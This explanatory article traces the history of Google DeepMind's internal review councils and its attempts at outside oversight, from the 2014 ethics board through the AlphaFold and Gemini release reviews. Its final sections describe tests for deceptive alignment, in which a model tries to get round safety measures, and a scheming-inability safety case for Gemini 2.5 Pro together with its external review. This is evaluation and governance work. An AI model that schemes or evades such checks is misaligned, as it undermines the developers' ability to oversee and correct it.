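# Google DeepMind's blog on its internal responsibility and safety councils

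## DeepMind's review bodies and the early attempts at outside oversight, 2014 to 2021

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, combines two older groups, DeepMind and Google Brain. Its head, Demis Hassabis, co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Some posts on the laboratory's blog explain how it checked its research and products for possible harm, and these posts repeatedly mention two internal bodies. The Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) evaluates research, projects and collaborations against the AI Principles, Google's published rules for its AI work. The AGI Safety Council (ASC), which co-founder Shane Legg leads, analyses extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and recommends safety measures. Critics dispute that either council is independent, because the company that wants to release a model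 also employs the people who review it. From 2014 onwards, DeepMind and Google several times promised or tried outside oversight, but the attempts did not last.

### Five questions about independence

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) examines the choices a company faces when it sets up a body to promote its own ethical conduct. The analysis yields five questions for judging how independent such a body is of the managers whose decisions it reviews.

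- Who appoints the members? The company has to choose the founding members somehow, through its directors or a special committee. After that, Schuett and colleagues think, the body is more independent if it picks its own new members, since a company that keeps the power of appointment can steer it over time. They would also forbid the company to remove anyone over the substance of a decision.
- To whom do the members answer? Directors can replace senior executives, but many directors work part-time and depend on those executives for information. A review body with a direct line to the directors can correct for that. One that reports only to the executives cannot.
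- Can the body stop a launch? A contract can make an external body's decisions binding, though a company that ignores them risks nothing worse than contractual liability. For an internal body the authors consider legal force "very difficult, if not impossible" to secure. In 2023 they knew of one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which can overturn decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram.
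- Do outsiders see the findings? Publication gives even a purely advisory body some leverage, because a company that disregards public advice may face an outcry.
- Can the company dissolve the body quietly? Senior managers or directors can disband an internal body whenever they like. Outsiders can at least make the end a noisy one. Nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, the maker of Tasers, resigned in public in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them.

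The same authors acknowledge that independence has a drawback. Employees know whom to ask and how the company works, while outsiders depend on what the company chooses to show them. An internal group such as DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee, which reviewed the company's projects and papers, may therefore catch problems that a more independent body would never hear about, but its members have less protection if they give unwelcome advice.

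### The ethics board promised at the sale

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about $600m. Hassabis had spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms, which included a requirement that Google set up an ethics board. Neither company explained what the board was for. Within days, Lin and Selinger (2014) asked in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* what worried DeepMind so much that it had insisted on one. They pointed out that Google had bought seven robotics companies the previous December, including one with American military contracts, and that a lack of information leads to gossip. Later that year MIT Technology Review profiled Hassabis, and 9to5Google's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* singled out the board. The phrase "inside Google" suggests something closer to a company committee than to an outside regulator.

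According to the LessWrong essay *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google on the condition that Google would not allow the kind of unrestricted military use of DeepMind's technology that it has since accepted.

In October 2017, DeepMind launched a research unit on ethics and society. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI’s potential impact on society* (2017), citing the Guardian, reported that the unit was separate from the promised board. According to the article, the board had convened in early 2016, but the public still did not know who its members were or what they discussed.

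The most specific claims about the Ethics Board's powers come from Hal Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a long article published in March 2019 in 1843, the Economist's magazine. A person familiar with the sale told Hodson that the two companies had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the acquisition, and that senior London barristers had drafted it. Under this contract, the board would control DeepMind's core AGI technology whenever it came to exist, and Google could not take it over on its own. Another source, close to both companies, said that all three of DeepMind's founders (Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman) sat on the board. DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about the agreement, saying only that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days".

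If Hodson's sources were right, this board was a stronger instrument than anything Google set up later, because it rested on a contract rather than goodwill. But the contract covered only AGI, which did not exist, so the board had no evident say over the products and papers DeepMind was releasing. Because the founders sat on the board, it did much more to protect DeepMind from Google than to protect anyone else from DeepMind. Outsiders could not check any of this, since neither company had published the contract or the board members' names.

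### The SpaceX meeting and the plan for nine seats

An early attempt to bring in people from outside went badly. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby writes in *The Infinity Machine*, his biography of Hassabis, that DeepMind's safety board met in August 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Musk had invested in DeepMind before the sale and had warned loudly about the dangers of AI.

Musk was a logical choice of host given Hassabis's aims. According to a LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's biography, Hassabis hoped to manage the risks of powerful AI by bringing the best developers onto a single team, an idea sometimes likened to the Manhattan Project. A board that included influential people who worried about AI could help keep them on the same side. But Musk feared AI controlled by a big corporation, and had reacted strongly against the view of Larry Page, Google's co-founder, that it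 was "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity. Musk was also already discussing a new laboratory with others, which they announced as OpenAI in December 2015. He was now backing the main competitor of the company he had been asked to help oversee, and the board did not meet again.

The date conflicts with the Guardian's account, in which the promised board convened in early 2016. The gathering at SpaceX and the panel in Hodson's contract may have been separate bodies, or the company may have started again with different people after the first meeting failed. Either way, the episode showed that good rules do not solve the problem of whom to appoint. Outsiders who know enough about AI to check a laboratory, and are influential enough for its owner to listen, often have their own plans in AI. Schuett and colleagues warn that a conflict of interest can have an outsized effect on a small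 board.

The next plan was for a board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet (the holding company that Google created in 2015 as its own parent) and three independents. If each member had one vote and a simple majority decided, a motion would need five votes to pass. Neither company could win alone, and if they voted on opposite sides, the one that won over two independents would prevail. That would have given outsiders real power for the first time, but only when DeepMind and Alphabet disagreed. If both wanted a launch, they would have six votes for it and the independents could only object. The independents' influence would also have depended heavily on who chose them.

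Talks about DeepMind's status, under the name Project Mario, went on for years. During that time, DeepMind ran a much more open experiment in one part of its business.

### The health reviewers

DeepMind launched a health division in February 2016. Its first product was Streams, an app that alerts hospital staff to patients at risk of acute kidney injury. The app needed access to patients' records. King (2018) writes in a DeepMind blog post, *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, that the company set up a panel of Independent Reviewers at the launch. The Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, says the reviewers were invited in June 2016, so the company may have announced the panel before filling it.

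The panel initially had nine members, including Richard Horton, the editor of the Lancet, and the former member of parliament Julian Huppert, who chaired it. They were unpaid, signed no non-disclosure agreements, and could commission outside experts of their own choosing at DeepMind's expense. Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren’t clear how it uses health data* put the budget at £50,000, with a further £9,315 spent. DeepMind required only that the panel publish a report every year. Hetan Shah, who then ran the Royal Statistical Society, urged other companies that handle sensitive data to copy the arrangement.

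The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) published its first report in July 2017. The day before, Britain's Information Commissioner had ruled that the Royal Free hospital trust in London broke data protection law when it gave DeepMind patients' details to test the Streams app. The reviewers had commissioned their own legal opinion on the matter and a security audit of the app, which found some minor vulnerabilities. They asked DeepMind to publish its future contracts with public bodies with few or no redactions. In the blog post *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health*, Suleyman and King (2017) thanked the reviewers and promised changes. Suleyman added that the company had wanted people "who could be angry and critical".

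Mike Bracken, one of the reviewers, left in December 2017. Several people familiar with the matter told Hodson that Bracken considered the panel more window-dressing than genuine oversight. He had asked Suleyman to give the reviewers the accountability and powers of non-executive directors, and by this account Suleyman scoffed. A DeepMind spokesperson had "no recollection" of the incident. Huppert defended the panel, saying it offered "more radical governance" than Bracken had expected, since directors owe their company confidentiality and the reviewers could speak openly.

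Both had a point. Unlike non-executive directors, the reviewers could not vote against a decision, but they could tell the public nearly anything, while directors generally cannot make their objections public.

In its second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) asked how far the health division could "insulate itself" if Alphabet one day told it to break a promise, and how much a new chief executive could undo. The reviewers recommended that DeepMind find ways to make its public commitments hold through a change of leadership or a decision by its owners, even where the law did not require it. They also published the terms of their own service, which now included an honorarium of £6,157 a year and a requirement to give DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report. The panel's chair and a DeepMind representative would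 nominate new reviewers together, but the final decision lay with Suleyman, DeepMind's head of applied AI, who had founded the division under review.

In November 2018 Google created its own health division, and five days later news broke that it would absorb DeepMind Health. The partner hospitals had three days' notice. Suleyman had written in 2016 that patient data would never "be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services", so the move looked to many like a broken promise. DeepMind replied that no contract had yet moved to Google, that none would move without the hospital's consent, and that the change did not allow Google to use patient data in its other products.

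In April 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was disbanding the panel too. Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* brought the news to a wider public, and Slashdot excerpted the Journal's story under the headline *Google Quietly Disbanded Another AI Review Board Following Disagreements*. The health reviewers had the best claim to openness of all the bodies in this history. They described in print how their work might come to nothing, but they had no means of preventing it.

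### The AI Principles and the external council

Meanwhile, Google began work in 2017 on Project Maven, a contract to help the US Department of Defense analyse drone footage with AI. Thousands of employees signed a letter of protest, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In June 2018 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the company's AI Principles.

They had two parts. The first gave seven aims: AI at Google should be socially beneficial, avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, be built and tested for safety, be accountable to people, protect privacy, uphold high scientific standards, and go only to uses in keeping with the other aims. The second part listed four kinds of application that Google would not pursue:

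- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, or other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly help to do so;
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Pichai added that Google would go on working with governments and the military in other fields, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

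The ban on overall harm was much looser than the fairly clear ban on weapons. Where Google saw a material risk of harm, it would proceed only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The rule therefore depended on the judgment of an internal reviewer at Google. Schuett and colleagues write that principles are necessarily vague and need someone to interpret them. They suggest that a reviewer could read "be socially beneficial" as forbidding the release of a model that people can easily misuse, or could read it far more generously. The list still gave outsiders a fixed public text to compare with the company's conduct, at least until Google dropped it in the revision of February 2025.

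In March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a group of outsiders who would advise it on such questions. Piper (2019), in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*, reported that it would have had eight members and met four times that year, on subjects including military work, biased algorithms and the use of AI by authoritarian states. It planned to publish summaries of its discussions. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* records that thousands of employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her comments about transgender people and the foundation's scepticism about climate change. Another member, Dyan Gibbens, ran a drone company, which was awkward so soon after Maven. A third, the privacy researcher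 Alessandro Acquisti, resigned on Twitter. Google cancelled the council on 4 April, little more than a week after announcing it.

The council's dissolution was very public, and it is hard to fault the employees for objecting openly. But the council was dissolved over its membership before anyone could find out whether Google would have taken its advice. Schuett and colleagues treat it as the standard example of how a bad first round of appointments can cause a board to fail. The council would have had little control over launches in any case, since it was to meet only four times a year and had no binding powers.

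### The end of Project Mario

The talks over DeepMind's independence outlasted both the health panel and the council, but in May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that they had failed. DeepMind's founders had sought, among other things, a legal structure like those used by non-profit groups, reasoning that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google, which was paying for the research, would not agree. DeepMind had lost £477m in 2019 alone, up from £282m two years earlier. Hassabis had told the staff in April that the negotiations were over. According to the Journal, an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work from then on, whereas the plan for nine seats would have given Alphabet a third of the votes.

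According to Mallaby, Hassabis concluded from these events that taking part in Google's leadership decisions would do more for safety than a formal structure could. The record gave that view some support. The safety board had broken up over a rivalry, and the health reviewers' published warnings had not stopped Google from taking over the division they reviewed. Someone involved in the decisions can also change a plan before it is settled, whereas a review board tends to see it late.

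But this kind of influence depends on one person and can be lost. In 2019 Hodson listed its sources: the loyalty of DeepMind's researchers to Hassabis, the good publicity the laboratory brought to Google, and the sympathy of Page, who ran Alphabet until that December. Nor can outsiders tell when such influence has changed a decision, since executives who argue against a launch and lose do not publish their objections. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain and put Hassabis in charge of the combined unit, which made the person relied on to argue for caution responsible for releasing Google's most advanced models.

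## The Institutional Review Committee and the AlphaFold releases, 2021 to 2024

When its talks with Google failed in 2021, DeepMind still had the Institutional Review Committee (IRC), an internal group that looked for possible harm in its research. The company described its review process in two blog posts in 2022. The second covers one project, the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, from the first questions about risk to its release, so it is the best source on what the committee did.

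### The committee and the Operating Principles

Lila Ibrahim joined DeepMind as chief operating officer in 2018. In *Building a culture of pioneering responsibly* (May 2022), she wrote that one of her first projects was to formalise a "multidisciplinary leadership group" that advises on the risks and social impact of the company's research. She gave the group no name or objective until it had met several times, because she wanted people to talk candidly first. She does not name the group in the post.

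The name IRC appears four months later in *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022), a post whose five authors include Ibrahim. The IRC is probably the earlier group or grew out of it, though the post does not connect them. It met every two weeks to evaluate projects, papers and collaborations. Its rotating experts included machine learning researchers, ethicists, safety experts, engineers, security experts and policy staff. According to the post, they regularly found ways to spread a technology's benefits, suggested research or applications "to change or slow", and identified projects that needed outside advice.

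Those powers are advisory, whereas many universities and companies have research ethics committees that can reject research. Such committees have reviewed research before it starts since the 1960s, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022). The IRC may have had the power to reject research too, but DeepMind did not claim this in either post. Even this power might not be enough, since the Institute considers the role and scope of most research ethics committees too limited for the ethical problems of AI research.

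DeepMind also did not name the IRC's members or say who chose them or whom they reported to, which leaves most of the five questions about independence unanswered. It did not mention the board of senior Google executives that, according to the Wall Street Journal, was to review DeepMind's work from 2021, so readers of the posts cannot tell whether that board could overrule the IRC.

The committee's job was to help put DeepMind's Operating Principles into practice. Kavukcuoglu and colleagues list these only in the post's illustrations. The principles include six commitments: social benefit; scientific excellence and integrity; safety and ethics; accountability to people; sharing knowledge responsibly; and diversity, equity and inclusion. They also include four refusals, which match those in Google's AI Principles of 2018. The commitment to share knowledge responsibly mattered most for AlphaFold,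 but a reviewer could cite it in favour of publishing everything or of holding something back.

In June 2023, two months after the merger with Google Brain, Ibrahim answered questions by email for TNW's *Inside Google DeepMind’s approach to AI safety* (2023). The article describes an internal review committee with the same mix of professions, and Operating Principles that ruled out autonomous weapons, among other things. The committee and the principles therefore seem to have survived the merger at first. The article gives no new information about the committee's powers.

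### The release of AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape by experiment is slow and expensive, whereas AlphaFold predicts it from the amino acid sequence. In 2020 DeepMind was preparing AlphaFold 2 for CASP, a contest held every two years in which teams predict structures that experimenters have only just worked out. The company realised that the system might do very well, and asked how it could speed up biology, what unintended consequences it might have, and how to share it responsibly.

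DeepMind lacked expertise in many of these areas, so it consulted more than 30 leading figures in biology, biosecurity, bioethics, human rights and other fields. Their advice covered three main subjects.

- **Misuse.** DeepMind began cautiously, worrying about both accidents and deliberate harm. The discussions persuaded it that AlphaFold would not make it "meaningfully easier" to cause harm with proteins, because so many practical barriers remained, though future advances would need their own evaluation. Many of the experts argued strongly for free and widespread access. "Many" leaves room for some who disagreed, but the authors report no such view.
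- **Confidence.** AlphaFold estimates how reliable each part of a prediction is. DeepMind had considered leaving out the predictions in which the system had low confidence. The experts urged it to keep them and advised it on how to present them. TNW adds a reason why this was useful: low confidence is often a good sign that a protein is inherently disordered, meaning that it has no fixed shape to predict.
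- **Unequal benefits.** The experts encouraged DeepMind to give hands-on help to underfunded fields, such as research on neglected tropical diseases, so that the new tool would not widen the gaps between fields.

Kavukcuoglu and colleagues write that the IRC then "endorsed" several releases. DeepMind published the method in Nature with open-source code on 15 July 2021. In a press statement that day, quoted in Fortune (2021), Hassabis called this a first step towards the company's pledge of "broad, free access". A week later DeepMind and EMBL-EBI, a public bioinformatics institute, opened a free database with predictions for the proteins in the human body. By September 2022 the database held more than 200 million structures, covering nearly all catalogued proteins, with labels for high and low confidence. The IRC also endorsed partnerships with groups working on Chagas disease, leishmaniasis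 and enzymes that break down plastic.

The post does not mention a change in the terms for using AlphaFold 2's parameters, or weights, which are the numbers the model learns in training. Without them, a user of the code would have to train the model again. The instructions that DeepMind published with the code at first allowed only non-commercial use of the parameters. A later version also allowed commercial use, provided that users gave credit. This widened access, and it would be useful to know whether the IRC discussed it.

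The authors report almost nothing about the committee's own part in the release beyond the word "endorsed", and they credit the outside experts with the only change of plan they describe. DeepMind also had reasons for openness unrelated to the review. After its half-hour talk at CASP in 2020, it gave no sign of when scientists would get access, and some researchers feared it would keep the code to itself. A University of Washington team built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, partly from ideas in the talk. Once a rival system existed, keeping AlphaFold 2 secret would have done less for either safety or profit.

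### The biosecurity assessment of AlphaFold 3

On 8 May 2024 Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs announced AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins interact with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including many drugs. Isomorphic is a drug-design company that grew out of DeepMind's research in 2021, and Hassabis runs both. DeepMind published its account of its review of AlphaFold 2 fourteen months after that model's release. *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (Griffin, Howard and colleagues, 2024), an account of the new model's risks, came out on the day of the launch.

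According to the paper, a team called Responsible Development and Innovation worked with AlphaFold's developers and outside experts on an Ethics and Safety Assessment, which identified possible risks and benefits and judged how likely and how large each one was. The Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) then reviewed the assessment and gave "further feedback on the release". The paper also describes the RSC as having worked closely with the researchers since before AlphaFold's release in 2021, though the 2022 post names the IRC as the reviewing body at that time. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page likewise calls the RSC "longstanding". The RSC looks very much like the IRC under a new name, though none of these documents confirms it.

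Griffin and colleagues report that more than 50 experts were consulted, in fields from DNA synthesis and virology to national security. That figure covers AlphaFold's whole development, so it probably includes the 30 or so experts from the first round and is not a count of new experts consulted on AlphaFold 3.

Griffin and colleagues responded to two worries about risk. Someone planning an attack could use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to find information or fix failed experiments, or use a specialised biology model to design a more harmful toxin or a more transmissible pathogen. Griffin and colleagues replied that AlphaFold predicts the structure of molecules that the user specifies, and is neither a language model nor a design tool. They also compared it with what anyone could already get, including other AI tools and the Protein Data Bank, a public archive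 of about 200,000 experimentally determined structures, some from viruses and other pathogens. They concluded that AlphaFold 3 was safe to release and brought no "material uplift in risk" compared with other readily available, state-of-the-art structure-prediction tools.

This finding is about how much difference one more tool makes, so it depends on which tools are already available. If AlphaFold 2 is one of them, DeepMind's earlier release makes the next one look safer. Google's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules* (2024) also reports that the new model improved on existing methods by at least 50% in predicting how proteins interact with other types of molecule. Griffin and colleagues do not measure how much that improvement might help someone with bad intentions. Their conclusion may well be right, but readers have to take it on trust from unnamed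 experts. Griffin's co-authors include John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold 2, and Pushmeet Kohli, who headed DeepMind's scientific research and also helped write the 2022 post.

The company did add one safeguard. It planned to block a small number of viral protein sequences on AlphaFold Server, the website where scientists could use the model. Griffin and colleagues present this as an experiment in screening, meant to prepare for riskier future models.

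### The dispute over the code

Access to AlphaFold 3 was much more restricted than access to AlphaFold 2. Scientists could use the server only for non-commercial work and were limited to 10 predictions a day, later raised to 20. They had to choose small molecules from a fixed list, so they could not test new drug candidates on it. Nature published the paper with pseudocode instead of code. Pseudocode is an outline of the algorithms that a programmer would have to turn into working software.

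*AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, an open letter to Nature's editors by Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues, objected that other scientists could not test the AlphaFold 3 paper's claims. One of the letter's ten authors, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for Nature and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The letter accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but said that this amount of disclosure suited "an announcement on a company website", not a scientific paper, and that rebuilding the model from the pseudocode would take months. More than 1,000 people had signed by the end of May, according to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst*. Nature defended itself in an editorial, arguing that private companies fund most of the world's research and that journals should work with them so that they submit their work to peer review.

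The reason DeepMind gave for restricting access to AlphaFold 3 was commercial. Kohli told Nature's reporters that the company wanted scientists to have access, but without "compromising Isomorphic’s ability to pursue commercial drug discovery", as quoted in The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024). Johnson (2024), in *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source*, pointed out that DeepMind had never explicitly given biosecurity as a reason for limiting access. Magdalena Skipper, Nature's editor-in-chief, did list biosecurity among the factors the journal considers when deciding whether authors must share code, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability for Google DeepMind protein* (2024).

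Kohli's explanation fits the facts best. His colleagues had just concluded that the model was safe to release, and the bans on commercial use and on new drug-like molecules protected the business Isomorphic was in. The limits may also have had some safety value, because a company can police its own server more easily than a model people download, but Griffin and colleagues do not give this as a reason for them.

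After more than 500 people had signed the letter, Kohli and Max Jaderberg of Isomorphic announced on X that the team was working on a release for academic use within six months. "Working on" may mean that some plan already existed, but the timing suggests that the protest at least sped it up. On 11 November 2024 the company released the code and the weights. Only universities, non-profit groups, government bodies and other non-commercial organisations could use the weights. Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, told researchers to expect a form and a wait of two or three days for approval. Google did not mention a new risk assessment in its short note on the release, although researchers with the weights no longer needed the server where Google had planned to block viral sequences.

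### Disagreements, rejected options and stopped launches

Neither account describes reviewers stopping a launch or arguing with the developers. The only rejected option in the 2022 post is leaving out the low-confidence predictions, which DeepMind published because outsiders argued against omitting them. Nobody outside the company knows what the RSC's "further feedback" on AlphaFold 3 was or whether it changed anything.

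A committee that approved everything would have left the same public record as the IRC did with AlphaFold. That record doesn't show that the reviewers were weak, since a committee that meets every two weeks can raise problems before anyone has to refuse anything, and AlphaFold may simply have deserved approval. Outsiders can check the results that DeepMind described, such as the open code and the confidence labels in the database, but not what would have happened without the review. DeepMind also chose its example after the release had gone well, when hundreds of thousands of people had used AlphaFold and the company knew of no misuse. One success picked in this way is little evidence of how often the IRC asked for changes, or how it handled a project that it disliked.

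AlphaMissense, a DeepMind model from September 2023 that helps researchers understand rare genetic diseases, comes closer to a restriction on safety grounds. Johnson says DeepMind shared the source code but withheld parts of the model to "prevent use in potentially unsafe applications". He says the company's responsible AI team and an anonymous outside biosafety expert had assessed the decision, but he doesn't mention the IRC.

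Companies can also publish decisions against a launch. Google did so for Imagen, a model that makes images from text, in its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022), which covers Google's separate review process. Google at first blocked Imagen from generating people, even in internal tests. Researchers then tested a filter on 20,000 synthetic faces and loosened the rule to allow people without photorealistic faces. Google still decided not to release Imagen to the public at that time, partly because it tended to depict people with lighter skin and to match professions to gender stereotypes. According to the report, most projects win approval if they adopt the reviewers' suggestions. DeepMind's two posts don't indicate how often the IRC approves projects.

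The AlphaFold releases were also easy cases in one respect, because commercial interest never conflicted strongly with caution. DeepMind gave AlphaFold 2 away, and with AlphaFold 3 the commercial interest favoured restricting access. Review is harder when a company stands to gain from launching quickly. Google reports one such case in the same update, its conversational model LaMDA, which went through eleven reviews. A council of senior product, research and business executives reviewed it twice in 2022 and chose further testing and safeguards over an earlier launch.

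## The two councils and the review of model launches, 2023 to 2026

After the April 2023 merger, Google DeepMind built Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot and the AI answers in its search engine. Its reviewers now had to judge models that Google was eager to release. The company's accounts of this work are mainly about the RSC. They are mostly consistent about what the council examines, but they use different verbs for what it does next. This matters because a council that only advises cannot stop a launch.

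### The statement for the UK AI Safety Summit

In September 2023, shortly before hosting an international summit on AI safety, the British government asked Google DeepMind how it handled seven areas of safety. Google DeepMind (2023) replied in October with a step-by-step account of how it reviews a model. The Responsible Development and Innovation team assesses whether a planned model may pose ethical or safety risks. If so, the team and the developers write an Ethics and Safety Assessment, including planned safeguards, and update it as the work goes on. The same team later helped assess AlphaFold 3.

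The leading models also go through tests. In 2023 the tests for language models covered harmful content and fairness, and the company was still developing tests for dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks or replicating without human help.

The RSC considers the assessment and test results, then "makes recommendations" about whether to continue developing the model or to deploy it, and about the conditions a project should meet. Its members are a rotating group of senior leaders who are supposed to represent the company's teams and functions. Rotation brings in people who know the work, but a reviewer may have to ask former colleagues on the council to approve a project the following year.

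According to the same statement, the RSC had held regular review meetings for more than five years, so since 2018 at the latest. Ibrahim formalised her leadership group at about that time, and both the RSC and the IRC had rotating members, which strengthens the case that they are one body. But the company did not name a predecessor in the statement. If they are the same body, its membership may have become more senior, because the 2022 post listed ethicists, engineers and security experts, not senior leaders.

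Google also had a Responsible AI Council, which included senior executives, to assess "novel and high-risk issues" in developing and deploying models. Its remit overlapped with the RSC's, and the statement includes no rule for disagreements between the two.

For more powerful future models, the company was considering a stricter system. Each model would get a risk category before training, based on its expected performance, and each category would have its own safeguards. This would reverse the usual burden of persuasion, because the safeguards would apply unless developers convinced an expert committee to relax them.

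### The chairs and the AGI Safety Council

Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) named the people who run the councils in *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, a post of 2 April introducing a long paper on how Google DeepMind hopes to prevent severe harm from AGI. Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, co-chaired the RSC with Helen King, the senior director of responsibility. Legg, one of the post's four authors, led the ASC, which made recommendations. The post describes the two councils as working closely together to evaluate AGI research, "advising and partnering with" research and product teams.

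A chief operating officer has the standing to make developers listen, but she also shares responsibility for keeping the company's work on schedule. "Partnering" has a similar drawback, because reviewers who help a team from early on can fix problems more easily but are partly judging their own work by launch.

The wording differs slightly on the company's undated *Responsibility & Safety* page, which now calls King a vice-president and says the ASC works with the RSC "to safeguard our processes, systems and research" against extreme risks from future AGI. "Safeguard" sounds stronger than "recommend", but the page mentions no new powers. Neither the page nor the post names any ASC member except Legg.

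In *On Google's Safety Plan*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) praised Google for publishing its plan and stating its assumptions openly. One assumption is that AI will not improve in large, sudden jumps, so the company can test its methods as it goes. Mowshowitz did not think this was safe to assume. If a DeepMind experiment did produce such a jump, someone would have to raise the alarm despite heavy pressure not to, and Mowshowitz wanted the company to decide in advance who that would be and what would happen next. The ASC is the obvious candidate, but Dragan and colleagues describe it only as analysing and recommending, so it would be of little use in an emergency unless someone else had already committed to acting on its recommendations.

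### Who decides on a release

In the 2023 statement, the RSC made recommendations. Over the next two years the company described its role in several other ways.

- In April 2024, *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024), a paper on how Google DeepMind tests its models, described the RSC as a panel of senior experts that reviews work on ethical and safety grounds. Both councils could also "steer and request work" in areas critical to safety.
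- In August 2024, according to *Imagen 3* (2024), the technical report on an image generator, the RSC reviewed a model's performance before launch "to make release decisions".
- On 2 April 2025, Dragan and colleagues used "evaluate", "advise" and "partner".
- On 22 April 2025, Google (2025) told the OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries, that the RSC was Google DeepMind's "governance body" and that "RSC decisions inform releases".
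- In July 2025, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on that generation of models, repeated most of the OECD passage, but now the RSC "informs release decisions".

Only the Imagen 3 wording gives the RSC the final say. In the OECD version, the council makes a decision that then feeds into the release. In the Gemini 2.5 version, someone else might be making all the decisions. The OECD and Gemini 2.5 passages are so alike that the change may only be an editor's tidying, and it would be unwise to draw conclusions from it about who holds authority at the company.

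Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (February 2025) says that "executive reviewers with expertise in responsible AI" assess the test results, safeguards and risks before making a launch decision. These executives could be the members of the RSC, which would make the Imagen 3 wording literally true. They could also be managers who receive the RSC's advice. The second reading fits more of the documents, since "recommend", "advise" and "inform" are odd words for a body that makes the final decision. The difference may be smaller in practice than it looks, because few managers would lightly ignore a council that the chief operating officer co-chairs.

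The same documents describe some effects of review, which the accounts of AlphaFold mostly did not. In its 2023 statement, Google DeepMind said the RSC had helped prompt safeguards such as SynthID, a tool that puts a hidden watermark in AI-generated images. Reviews of early models that handle both text and images showed that the company needed better ways to measure discriminatory bias across combinations of the two, which led to new tests.

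According to *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the first Gemini models, Google's AI Principles team also carried out a separate review of products, assessing the risks of those such as the paid chatbot Gemini Advanced before launch. For the version of Gemini Ultra that Google planned to sell to developers and businesses, this review led to extra safety tests on business data and extra safeguards. In each of these cases, review added something to a project, but Google's account of LaMDA, in which executives chose more testing over an earlier launch, remains the clearer example of review delaying a launch.

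### Gemini 2.5 from development to release

According to the Gemini 2.5 report, the RSC reviewed the first ethics and safety assessments of any new capabilities during development and gave feedback. The developers also used automated red teaming, in which software attacks the model to find requests that it handles badly.

After the developers trained the model, a group outside their team ran what the company calls assurance evaluations. These used held-out data, meaning test questions the developers had not seen and so could not train the model to pass. This is a real form of independence, although the testers and developers worked for the same company.

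If a model has new capabilities or performs much better than its predecessor, outside groups also test it, including subject experts and a government body. Google's report to the OECD describes this testing for an earlier model, Gemini 1.5. The outside groups designed their own methods, and some worked on the tests full-time while others worked a day or two a week. They reported their results to an internal team and to the company's governance groups, so the company still controlled what the public learned.

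Google DeepMind also tested Gemini 2.5 under its Frontier Safety Framework, the written protocol for severe risks. The framework sets Critical Capability Levels, which are thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm if the company took no countermeasures. For Gemini 2.5 the tests covered four areas:

- cyberattacks;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- research on machine learning itself;
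- deceptive alignment, in which a model knows that its goals differ from its instructions and tries to get round the safety measures.

The company sets an alert threshold below the critical level. A model that reaches the threshold may reach the critical level before the next round of tests. If progress speeds up, the company can test more often or move the threshold.

The RSC then reviewed the results of the assurance evaluations and informed the release decision. The report does not include the council's advice or the name of whoever made the decision.

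### An outside review of a safety case

DeepMind researchers published one detailed safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one addressed scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The researchers argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both situational awareness, roughly an understanding of what it is and where it is running, and the ability to act covertly as well as the most skilled humans. They then used test tasks to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both abilities.

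Barrett and colleagues (2026) reviewed this argument externally in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on it for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for judging safety cases that is meant to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. After reading the case separately, they worked out how a model in use inside Google might cause harm, looked for flaws at each step and built three counter-arguments. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but had little other contact with them.

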